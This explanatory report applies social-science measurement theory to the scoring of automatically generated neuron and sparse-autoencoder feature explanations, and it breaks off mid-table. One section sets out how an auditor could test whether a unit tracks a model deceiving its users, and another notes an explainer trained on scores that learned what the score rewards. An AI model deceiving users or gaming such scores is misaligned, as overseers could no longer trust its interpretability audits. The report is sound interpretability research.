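# Validating automatically generated explanations of neurons with measurement theory from social science

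## How neuron explanations are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A description might read "words for movement on foot" or "the word 'together' when it follows 'get'". Researchers now produce millions of these descriptions, far more than people could check, so a language model also grades them. People usually take the numerical grade to show how good the description is, and often how interpretable the part itself is.

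An explanation score, like a score on an intelligence test or an anxiety questionnaire, stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed measurement theory to work out what conclusions such a score supports. They ask what the test is meant to measure, whether the result repeats, and what else raises or lowers it. Answering these questions for an explanation score requires knowing in detail how the score is produced.

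### Neurons, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer happens in neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is one number per token, called the neuron's activation on that token. Most neurons are strongly active on only a small share of text, and an explanation is an attempt to describe what that text has in common.

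The pattern a neuron responds to is sometimes easy to see. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the neurons that OpenAI researchers found in GPT-2 XL, a model the company released in 2019. One is active on "ran", "walked", "tiptoed" and similar words. Another is active on "had", but only in hypothetical contexts, where things could have gone differently. A third is active on breaks in a sequence, such as the 5 in "1, 2, 3, 5".

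Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, so much of the field has moved to explaining the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. Its encoder turns that activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activity from the list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature and, like a neuron, has one activation per token. The SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) have up to 262,000 features, fewer than 60 of which are nonzero at a time. In this report, "unit" means either a neuron or an SAE feature.

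There are too many units for people to label. GPT-2 XL is small by present standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, but it has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). At five minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need more than twelve years to label them. A single SAE with 131,000 features, covering one layer of one model, would take more than five years. These labels cannot be reused for a newly trained SAE, because its features are different.

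### The explain, simulate and score method

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, introduced the method that most later work builds on. An explainer model, GPT-4, writes a short explanation of each neuron in the subject model, GPT-2 XL. A simulator model, also GPT-4, then tries to predict the neuron's activations from that explanation.

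According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team first ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts containing its highest single activations.

These five go to the explainer, along with a few solved examples of the task. Each line of text contains one token, a tab, and the neuron's activation on that token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The explainer outputs a phrase or a sentence. It isn't given the neuron's weights or the neuron's effect on the model's output, so the explanation covers only the text on which the neuron is active.

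Next, the simulator gets the explanation and some excerpts that the explainer did not see, and predicts an activation for each token. It assigns a probability to every level from 0 to 10, and the expected value becomes the simulated activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had to use GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public interface did not return those probabilities for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues had the same problem. So almost from the start, different papers used different simulators to compute "the simulation score".

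The last step compares the simulated activations with the true ones. The simulation score is their Pearson correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes the formula out as OpenAI's released code computes it, with the tokens of all the scoring excerpts pooled together. If $a_i$ is the unit's true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ their averages over all tokens, then

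$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones. Guessing scores 0, and negative scores are possible.

The six-token sentence "They get together and work together" can illustrate how this works. Suppose a neuron is active on "together" mainly when "get" comes just before it, and the explainer has come up with two candidate explanations.

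| | They | get | together | and | work | together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated from "the word 'together'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated from "'together' after 'get'" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2, so their deviations from the average are −2, −1, 7, −2, −2 and 0, and their squares add up to 62. For the first explanation, the simulated values average 3, with deviations of −3, −3, 6, −3, −3 and 6, whose squares add up to 108. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the products gives 63. The score is 63 divided by the square root of 62 × 108, which is about 0.77.

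For the second explanation, the simulated values average 1, the squared deviations add up to 30, and the products add up to 42. The score is 42 divided by the square root of 62 × 30, or 0.97.

The better explanation scores higher, even though its simulated peak is 6 and the true peak is 9, because correlation depends on the pattern of the values and not on their scale. Doubling every simulated value, or adding 3 to each, would leave the score unchanged. But the first explanation still scores 0.77 despite leaving out the one thing that makes this neuron distinctive. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, criticized correlation scoring for the same reason in 2024, using a real type of feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the explanation "the word 'stop'" can mark every "stop" in every text and still reach a high correlation.

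### Which texts to score on

A simulation score also depends on the texts used to compute it, and there are two main ways to choose them. Random-only sampling draws every text at random from the corpus, which gives a fair picture of how the unit behaves on ordinary text if the sample is large. Top-and-random sampling combines the texts on which the unit is most active with random ones.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixture because they scored each feature on only ten fragments, about 640 tokens in total. For all but the most common features, a random sample of that size would probably contain no strong activations, leaving almost nothing to correlate. So they took five highly activating fragments, separate from the five they had shown to the explainer, and five random ones on which the activation varied at least a little. They skipped any feature whose activation varied within fewer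 than 20 of their 50,000 fragments. *Top-and-random* has since become the standard. Paulo and colleagues explain that oversampling the top texts introduces bias but is a cheap way to reduce noise when each simulation costs money. A unit's top-and-random score is a poor predictor of its score on random fragments alone.

### What the 2023 experiment found

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI considered most of these well-explained neurons not very interesting.

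Pichat and colleagues give the average score as about 0.15. Chen recomputed scores for a sample of 400 of the neurons on OpenAI's own top-and-random texts and got 0.160. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent and a score of 0.15 to about 2 percent.

Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons were mostly in early ones. *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that scores also fell steeply as the subject model grew, which was discouraging for a method meant for large models. More capable explainers did better, but GPT-4's explanations still scored below those that people wrote. OpenAI raised the scores somewhat by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and revise its explanation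 after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The team also tried replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring the change in the model's output, but this took a lot of compute, and they relied mostly on correlation.

These findings are about GPT-2-era neurons, and some later results differ. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score significantly higher than neurons. Scores in their SAEs were lowest in the first few layers and then stayed level, rather than declining with depth. Explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, scored about as well as a human's. This evidence is weak because, in EleutherAI's earlier version of the comparison, the human explanations came from one of the researchers and covered 35 features, and they were scored with a method described below that takes less compute than simulation.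 It does suggest that GPT-4's shortfall against humans in 2023 was not a lasting limit.

Researchers have also changed which examples they show the explainer and how they format them. Lee and colleagues pointed out that a column of tokens and numbers takes four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard to follow. They instead showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 and shortened the prompt by more than half. With GPT-4, the wording of the prompt made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues also keep the text whole, marking the activating tokens with special delimiters, and show the explainer 40 examples, compared with the five that Bills and colleagues used. They draw these examples from across the unit's range of activation instead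 of only from the top. Explanations based only on top examples were concise and specific but missed much of what the unit does. Sampling from the whole range could make explanations too broad to be informative.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of work because the grader must give a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is wasted for SAE features. A feature is at zero nearly all the time, so the main thing to get right is whether it is active at all. On this view, an explanation is a classifier that sorts texts into those that activate the unit and those that do not. It can be too broad ("stop" anywhere) or too narrow ("stop" after "don't", leaving out "won't").

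In detection scoring, the grader gets the explanation and several short texts with nothing marked in them, and judges whether each text fits the explanation. EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating texts for each feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts on which the feature was inactive. The grader saw them in batches of five. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 activating and 100 random texts.

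The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts the grader accepts and the share of inactive texts it rejects. Suppose it accepts 45 of the 50 activating texts and rejects 12 of the 20 inactive ones. The rates are 0.9 and 0.6, so the balanced accuracy is 0.75. Plain accuracy would be 57 out of 70, or 0.81, which is higher because the grader tends to accept texts and most of them are activating. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. Some papers, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the grader rates a random activating text higher than a random inactive one. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, but the two scores are not interchangeable.

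Fuzzing applies the same yes-or-no question to tokens. Each text has some tokens marked with delimiters, and the grader says whether they match the explanation. In some items the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit, and in the rest they are other tokens. A good explanation should let the grader tell the two cases apart.

Implementations of fuzzing differ in where they put the wrong marks. EleutherAI's 2024 version marked the wrong words in texts that activate the feature, which tests whether the explanation picks out the right words in those texts. In the fuzzing runs that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units and their explanations, the wrong marks are in texts where the feature is not active at all, so a grader can get the item right by noticing that the whole text is off topic.

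A difference between an explanation's detection and fuzzing scores can be informative. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the context they need may score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially when the tokens are common. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests for this reason.

They are also much cheaper than simulation. The table shows Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, along with what each grader has to do. It lists two prices for simulation because there are two ways to run it. The "all at once" version gets every prediction from a single pass over the text, but it needs the probabilities a model assigns to tokens in its own prompt, which the companies selling the strongest closed models do not provide. The other version generates the predictions one token at a time.

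| Score | What the grader gets besides the explanation | What it answers | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whole texts, unmarked | Yes or no per text | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | Texts with marked tokens | Yes or no per text | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | Whole texts, unmarked | A level from 0 to 10 per token | $3,600 | $31,500 |
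| Simulation, token by token | Whole texts, unmarked | A level from 0 to 10 per token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Token prices have changed since then, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute costs. With either grader, detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation, which is reason enough to choose it for scoring millions of features.

### Purity

In detection and fuzzing, researchers choose texts where the unit is active or inactive, and the grader has to tell which. Purity, one of four metrics that Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce in *FADE* to measure how well a description fits a unit, starts from the description instead. The grader sees the description and one text at a time from a natural corpus, without knowing whether the unit was active, and rates how strongly the text expresses the concept (0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly). Puri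 and colleagues discard the 1s as ambiguous, which leaves one set of texts that contain the concept and another that do not.

They then sort these texts by the unit's activation, highest first, and compute the average precision. Going down the list, each cut-off $j$ has a precision $p_j$, the share of texts so far that contain the concept, and a recall $r_j$, the share of all concept texts found so far. The score is

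$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Suppose there are five texts, three of which contain the concept. If the concept texts are in first, second and fourth place, the precisions at those places are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. If an unrelated text comes first and the concept texts take the next three places, the precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average drops to 0.64. Purity is meant to measure this effect of unrelated texts at the top of the ranking. For example, one feature in the FADE paper is described as responding to the word "each", but it is strongly active on many unrelated words as well, so its purity is low.

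The purity expected by chance depends on how common the concept is. In a large sample, an activation unrelated to the concept would have a purity roughly equal to the share of texts that contain the concept, so a purity of 0.3 may be good for a rare concept and bad for a common one.

A description can have high purity and still be too broad. Another feature in the paper is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Purity is high because the texts that activate the feature do contain the word "belt". The problem showed up in a different metric in the set, which is based on whether new texts that a model writes from the description activate the feature.

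Papers define purity differently. *FADE* uses it for a property of the unit's strong activations: they occur only where the concept is present. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses it for a property of the description, which should cover only things the unit responds to, and uses "coverage" for the requirement that the description include everything the unit responds to. If a unit is described as responding to "each" but is also active on many other words, the description lacks coverage by the survey's definition, and the unit lacks purity by *FADE*'s. Evaluation studies such as van der Ben and colleagues' have adopted *FADE*'s sense. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which compares descriptions in a structured language with ordinary prose, follows the same procedure, including discarding the 1s.

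### Who uses the scores

Most people encounter these explanations on Neuronpedia. It still offers OpenAI's 2023 method, which the site's Johnny Lin changed to support newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page. The site also hosts explanations from Paulo and colleagues for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and its stored fuzzing runs come from an adapted version of the same group's software. Visitors who look up a feature can find a score beside its explanation, and may reasonably use the score to judge whether to believe the explanation.

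Researchers who build SAEs average the scores over a sample of features and treat the result as a grade for the whole SAE. SAEBench, a public benchmark for comparing SAEs, includes a detection score of this kind, computed on windows of 21 tokens. The older protocol is still used too. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate them, on five top and five random fragments, as Cunningham and colleagues did two years earlier. According to van der Ben and colleagues, scores from pipelines like these are the main instrument for judging how interpretable SAE features are, and papers use them to argue that one SAE design is better than another.

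Scores are also used to train explainers. Paulo and colleagues suggest using them as a feedback signal, and Choi and colleagues had already done something similar in 2024. According to Puri and colleagues, the 2024 explainer was fine-tuned on descriptions selected for high simulation scores. It therefore learned to write descriptions with whatever features the simulation score rewards.

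## What an explanation score is supposed to measure

People may take a simulation score of 0.8 to show that the explanation is right, that the unit is interpretable, or that the model has a part devoted to a certain topic. These are different conclusions, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

### Constructs and the predictions around them

Some psychological tests are simple to check. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks only wants to know whether the scores predict good work, and can compute the correlation. A test of anxiety is harder to check because no outside criterion settles how anxious someone is, and a psychiatrist's rating is also fallible. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to check such tests. They called the property behind the scores a construct, meaning an attribute that people are assumed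 to have and that shows in their test performance.

Suppose, in their example, that test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to judge X as a predictor of sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible, and X might measure academic ambition instead. So the investigator collects more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If X measured ambition, it should have correlated with career aims, so that interpretation becomes hard to defend.

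This reasoning relies on a theory of what anxiety is and isn't related to. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that relate constructs to each other and, in some cases, to things people can observe. The network may lack detail, but researchers must infer the construct from the score by "explicit, public steps of inference". They must also agree on the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers who call a unit "interpretable" could disagree in the same way if they mean different things by the word.

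One of the failed tests in the 1955 paper closely resembles simulation scoring. Psychologists had measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on traits that affected how the judge saw everyone, so a high score was no evidence of insight into a particular person. The simulator has the judge's role in simulation scoring, and if it tends to assign high values to rare or striking words, it will score well on every unit that favors such words, regardless of the explanation.

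### Rival accounts of validity

Psychologists still disagree about what makes a score valid. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a judgment about what people conclude from a score and do with it. On this account, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. A vocabulary test might support the conclusion that someone reads English well, but not that they would make a good engineer.

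Messick names two main ways a score can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the construct. A top-and-random sample of ten fragments, for example, gives little information about a unit's weak and middling activations. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers who know the history lose marks because the exam is written in difficult prose. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils have already read the comprehension passage. Fuzzing is too easy in the same way when the wrong marks appear only in off-topic texts.

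Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. The American testing profession has since defined validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for proposed uses (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*).

Almost any fact about a test might be relevant, so researchers still have to decide which evidence to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave much less guidance on which kind a particular case required. He proposed choosing evidence based on the details of the interpretation. Someone who wants to use a score writes out the argument that leads from the number to the conclusion, then uses each step to identify what needs checking.

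Denny Borsboom, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, rejects much of this. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler rule: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. *Frankenstein's validity monster* (Borsboom and Wijsen, 2016) criticizes Messick, Kane and others for combining the separate questions of whether a test measures the attribute, how good the evidence for that is, and whether using the test is justified. An IQ test, for example, does not become a better measurement because society has benefited from it. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues have since defended a similar causal account in *Rethinking psychological measurement*.

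The disagreement affects whether a simulation score can be taken to show how much a unit matters to the model's output. A unit affects the output through the weights that carry its activation to later layers. If someone changed all of those weights and ran the model on the same texts, the unit's own activations would stay exactly the same, and so would its simulation score. Differences in a unit's effect therefore cannot, in a trained model, cause differences in its score, and by Borsboom's rule the score is not a measure of that effect. Messick could still allow a modest use. If units with high scores turned out to matter more on average, researchers might reasonably look at those units first, but they would have to show that correlation for each new kind of model.

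Borsboom's question seems the better one to start with. In psychology it often can't be answered, because nobody can trace how anxiety leads someone to tick a box on a questionnaire. But the calculation behind a simulation score is public, so we can see what can and can't affect it.

### From psychology to computing

Computer scientists took up these ideas through work on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) pointed out that many systems depend on quantities nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Designers infer these quantities from things they can record, using a measurement model whose assumptions may be wrong. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where police patrol. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their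 framework to language models that grade other models' work. The parts it lists include whether a measurement covers all relevant aspects of the construct, agrees with other measurements of it, predicts related outcomes, and fits what people already know about it.

van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, did the same for measures of social bias in language models. One widely used test compares how close certain words lie, in a model's numerical representation of its vocabulary, to pleasant and to unpleasant words. Its results shift with how common the words are and with which word lists the researcher picks, and they don't seem to predict bias in the systems built on those representations. The test had been measuring something, but "bias" was an optimistic name for it.

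Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with benchmarks. The statistical methods that psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores tended, when applied to language models, to extract a "capability" that was largely a stand-in for the model's size. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the concern to evaluations with several automated stages, where problems at one stage compound those at the next. Explanation scoring is such an evaluation, because the simulator works from whatever the explainer wrote.

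Van der Wal and colleagues warn that psychologists built their methods for people taking tests, so anyone who borrows them must decide what plays the part of the test-taker. With explanation scores, researchers are testing explanations when they choose between two explanations of the same neuron, units when they compare neurons with SAE features, and explainers when they compare GPT-4 with Claude as a writer of explanations. The same correlation is used in each case, but a fair comparison has to hold different things constant. For example, a low score in a comparison of units might only mean that the explainer missed something simple.

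### Four constructs behind one number

"A good score" can refer to at least four properties. The table lists each one, what it describes, and a more direct way to measure it.

| Construct | What has the property | A more direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy: how well the text lets a reader predict activations | An explanation paired with a unit | Predictions by several different graders on a large random sample of text |
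| Understandability: whether some short description captures the unit | A unit | The best description that many explainers, including people free to experiment, can find |
| Usefulness: whether the text helps someone do something | An explanation, for a given person and task | How well people do the task with the explanation and without it |
| Effect: what the unit does to the model's output | A unit inside a model | Changing the activation and observing the output |

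The simulation score comes closest to the first. Even there, it measures prediction by one particular simulator on the texts that someone chose.

An invented neuron shows how far the four can separate. Suppose it is active only on full stops, and more strongly each time, with an activation of 2 on the first full stop in a text, 4 on the next, then 6, then 8. The neuron is counting sentences. The explainer sees high numbers on full stops and writes "full stops". Now take a text of 40 tokens with four sentences of ten tokens each. The simulator predicts 8 on every full stop and 0 elsewhere. The squared deviations from the average add up to 110 for the true activations and 230.4 for the simulated ones, and the products add up to 144, so the score is

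$$r = \frac{144}{\sqrt{110 \times 230.4}} \approx 0.90$$

This neuron is well explained according to the standard OpenAI used in 2023. The explanation predicts where the neuron is active, but not how strongly. Yet the neuron has a simple description that nobody has found, and that description might not score any higher if the simulator counts badly.

Whether "full stops" is a useful label depends on the reader. It is good enough for someone who wants to locate the ends of sentences. Someone trying to find out why a model's paragraphs are all the same length would skip a neuron with that label, and could miss the one responsible. If later layers use the count to decide when to start a new paragraph, switching the neuron off might make paragraphs longer without changing the punctuation. But the label would still score 0.90 if later layers ignored the neuron altogether.

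An explanation can also predict a unit's activations very well but leave its reader with no idea what the unit is for. For example, a list of forty unrelated word fragments may do this.

### Whether prediction is enough

A skeptic could say that if an explanation is a classifier, as Paulo and colleagues propose, then it is either accurate or not, and its accuracy needs no hidden construct behind it. Cronbach and Meehl accept this kind of argument. They write that if people only want test X to predict sweating palms, it makes no sense to ask for another interpretation, because nobody has offered one yet.

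The skeptic is right for some purposes. For example, someone who wants a list of units that are active on medical text can use the scores unchanged, as long as the texts they search resemble the ones used for scoring.

Most users want an explanation to do more than predict activations on texts like those used to score it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a counselor who has to use a test to forecast a client's behavior in situations where nobody has correlated the test with anything. The counselor needs a general idea of what the test measures and what else that property leads to. An auditor who reads the label "deception" is in the same position. The auditor needs to predict what the model will do in circumstances the scoring texts never covered, and the label's success at predicting activations on web text gives little reason to trust it there.

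*What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, an online essay about automating interpretability, argues that a temperature reading is valuable because one number predicts so much else, including which of two objects will cool when they touch. Training a network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel would not capture this predictive power, and the essay gives the same reason for pessimism about training networks to imitate people's explanations of network parts. One commenter objected that human reports can be the most valid measure available if the thing being measured exists in people's heads. Both points seem right, but they concern different constructs. Asking people is a sensible way to find out whether they can understand a unit, since that depends partly on them, but their opinions don't establish what the unit does to the output.

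Some researchers would exclude the prediction-only view by definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which a valid mechanistic explanation has to identify a step-by-step causal chain, and statistical correlations don't count. Nearly all current neuron descriptions fail that test because they name the text a unit is associated with but none of the causal steps. The skeptic can fairly reply that this only settles how to use the word "explanation", but in doing so gives up the conclusions that made the scores interesting to auditors.

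The skeptic may also appeal to a wider dispute in the field. According to *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda argues for judging progress by empirical feedback on real models even when understanding is partial, while Leo Gao defends a long-term effort to find mechanisms that are necessary and sufficient for behavior. Nanda's position gives only limited support to a purely predictive score, because predicting a unit's activations is a small part of the feedback he wants.

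### Validity types in interpretability research

Several recent projects have tried to bring this vocabulary, or something like it, into interpretability. Most of them study circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, rather than descriptions of single units.

*The Five Validity Types*, a page on the website Mechanistic Validity (2026), takes four types of validity from the study of experiments in social science and adds one of its own. They cover whether the thing claimed is a coherent concept, whether the instrument is trustworthy, whether the evidence shows causation, whether the result holds elsewhere, and whether the interpretation goes beyond the evidence. The site's scheme requires baselines, such as the score the same procedure gives to random directions or to an untrained model, and explanation scores should be compared with such baselines too.

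However, it is better to treat the site as a checklist than as an authority. It has no named author, and its verdicts are inconsistent. According to one page, no published paper in the field has reached the site's highest tier, "Validated", but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* puts research on how a toy model does modular addition under the heading "Validated (within scope)". Some of the site's worked examples also use made-up figures.

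Other proposals have narrower aims. *Position* (2026), whose corresponding author is Zezheng Lin, criticizes papers that report a validation metric in support of a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would make the claim follow. A clear example would be offering a simulation score as evidence of what a unit does inside a model. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, wants researchers to register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene on the network with proper controls, and then check that the result generalizes. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, use ideas from the analysis of computer programs to state formal axioms that an interpretation should satisfy. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an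 interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

### From a score of 0.8 to "this unit represents deception"

Kane's method needs no consensus of that kind, because it starts from one particular conclusion. Suppose an explainer describes a unit as active on "text in which someone deceives another person", the explanation scores 0.8, and an auditor concludes that the unit represents deception. The argument needs at least these premises:

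1. The score would come out close to 0.8 again. To test this, researchers can repeat the scoring with new texts and a new run of the simulator.
2. The content of the explanation produced the score. The simulator might have done nearly as well from its general expectations about which words stand out. Giving it explanations written for other units, on the same texts, would show how far the score falls.
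3. The explanation holds for text in general. This calls for a large random sample, along with kinds of text that the original sample lacked, such as code, other languages or conversations with users.
4. The unit follows deception itself and not something that usually accompanies it, such as the words "lie" and "secret" or the style of crime fiction. Researchers can write pairs of texts to separate these, with deception in plain words on one side and "the secret of good bread" on the other.
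5. The unit responds when the model is the one deceiving. A unit could follow every liar in a novel and stay at zero while the model misleads a user. Testing this requires cases where there is independent evidence that the model has the correct information and asserts something else, compared with honest mistakes and with fiction.
6. The model uses the unit's activation as information about deception. Here researchers have to raise or lower the activation and see whether deceptive behavior changes while other behavior stays the same.

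If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them are true is about 53 percent. If one failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the score would be only weak evidence for it.

Even an explanation that scored 0.95 on the same texts would not help answer the question about the model's own deception or the question about use. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "deception", which leads us to expect that a deceiver knows the truth and says something else to be believed. Web text can show that a unit responds to descriptions of this behavior without giving the model any occasion to deceive.

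Until someone runs those tests, the auditor can claim only that the unit tends to be active on text a reader would describe as being about deception. That claim is justified if the score stays similar when the measurement is repeated, falls sharply for mismatched explanations and stays high on ordinary text.

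## Whether scores repeat when the test is run again

An auditor who relies on a score of 0.8 assumes that repeating the test would give a score close to 0.8. Psychologists call this property reliability. A score can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, but an unreliable score gives little information about any particular unit because it depends mostly on the circumstances of one test.

### True scores and errors

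Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score and an error:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average a unit would get if researchers could repeat the test endlessly. The error is the difference between the score on one occasion and that average. A true score can still be biased. If some cue helps the grader in every setting and adds 0.1 to the score, that 0.1 is part of the true score, and repeating the test will not reveal it.

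If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Nobody can observe $T$, so researchers test the same units several times and estimate this share from the spread of the results. The usual estimate is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, with $k$ tests per unit,

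$$ICC = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)\,W}$$

Here $W$ is the variance of each unit's scores, averaged over all units, and $B$ is $k$ times the variance of the units' averages. Three invented units illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Unit | First test | Second test | Second test, all scores raised by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In the first two columns of scores, the units' averages are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so $B$ is 0.08. $W$ is 0.013, and the ICC is 0.71. If the second test raises every score by 0.3, $W$ grows to 0.058 and the ICC drops to 0.16, although the units are still in the same order.

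*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) calls the simple formula "invalid and misleading" when scores shift together like this, and recommends also calculating two other versions. The absolute agreement ICC counts a shared shift as error and the consistency ICC ignores it, so a gap between them reveals the shift. In the example, the consistency ICC is 0.60 with or without the extra 0.3.

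The simple ICC is negative when $W$ is larger than $B$. Reliability can't be below zero, so a slightly negative ICC usually means that the test hardly distinguishes the units, or that a shared shift is much larger than the differences between them.

### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory combines every kind of error into one term. Lee Cronbach, who had introduced constructs with Meehl, later worked with other psychologists on generalizability theory, which estimates a separate variance for each source of error. Researchers can then see which part of the test is worth repeating.

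Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to grading by language models, using invented data. Three models grade 120 short written requests, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Someone who compared only repeated runs of one model with one wording would find a reassuring 0.93.

But another researcher might reasonably choose a different model or wording. In Kishore's data, the true differences between the requests have a variance of 1.089. The models disagree about which requests are better, with a variance of 0.154. Changes of wording add 0.052, particular combinations of model and wording add 0.072, and variation between runs adds 0.108. The reliability of a single grade for ranking the requests is therefore

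$$\frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108} \approx 0.74$$

Averaging five runs divides only the last term by five, raising the result to 0.78. Averaging one run from each of three models gives 0.87 with only three runs, because it reduces the largest source of error.

Some models and wordings are also harsher than others on every request. This doesn't affect a ranking, but it matters if someone compares the grades with a fixed pass mark or with grades from another study. Counting these differences in harshness as error lowers the reliability of a single grade to 0.67.

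Error in an explanation score can come from sources such as the texts, the explainer, the wording of the explanation, the grader, and the grader's variation from run to run.

### Four scores tested repeatedly

van der Ben and colleagues varied several of these sources in 2026. They studied SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They cut all texts to 32 tokens. Gemini Flash, a Google model, did all the grading and also wrote the explanations, except where the experiment compared it with GPT-4o-mini.

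The table shows each score's ICC when one thing changed, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The researchers count an ICC below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
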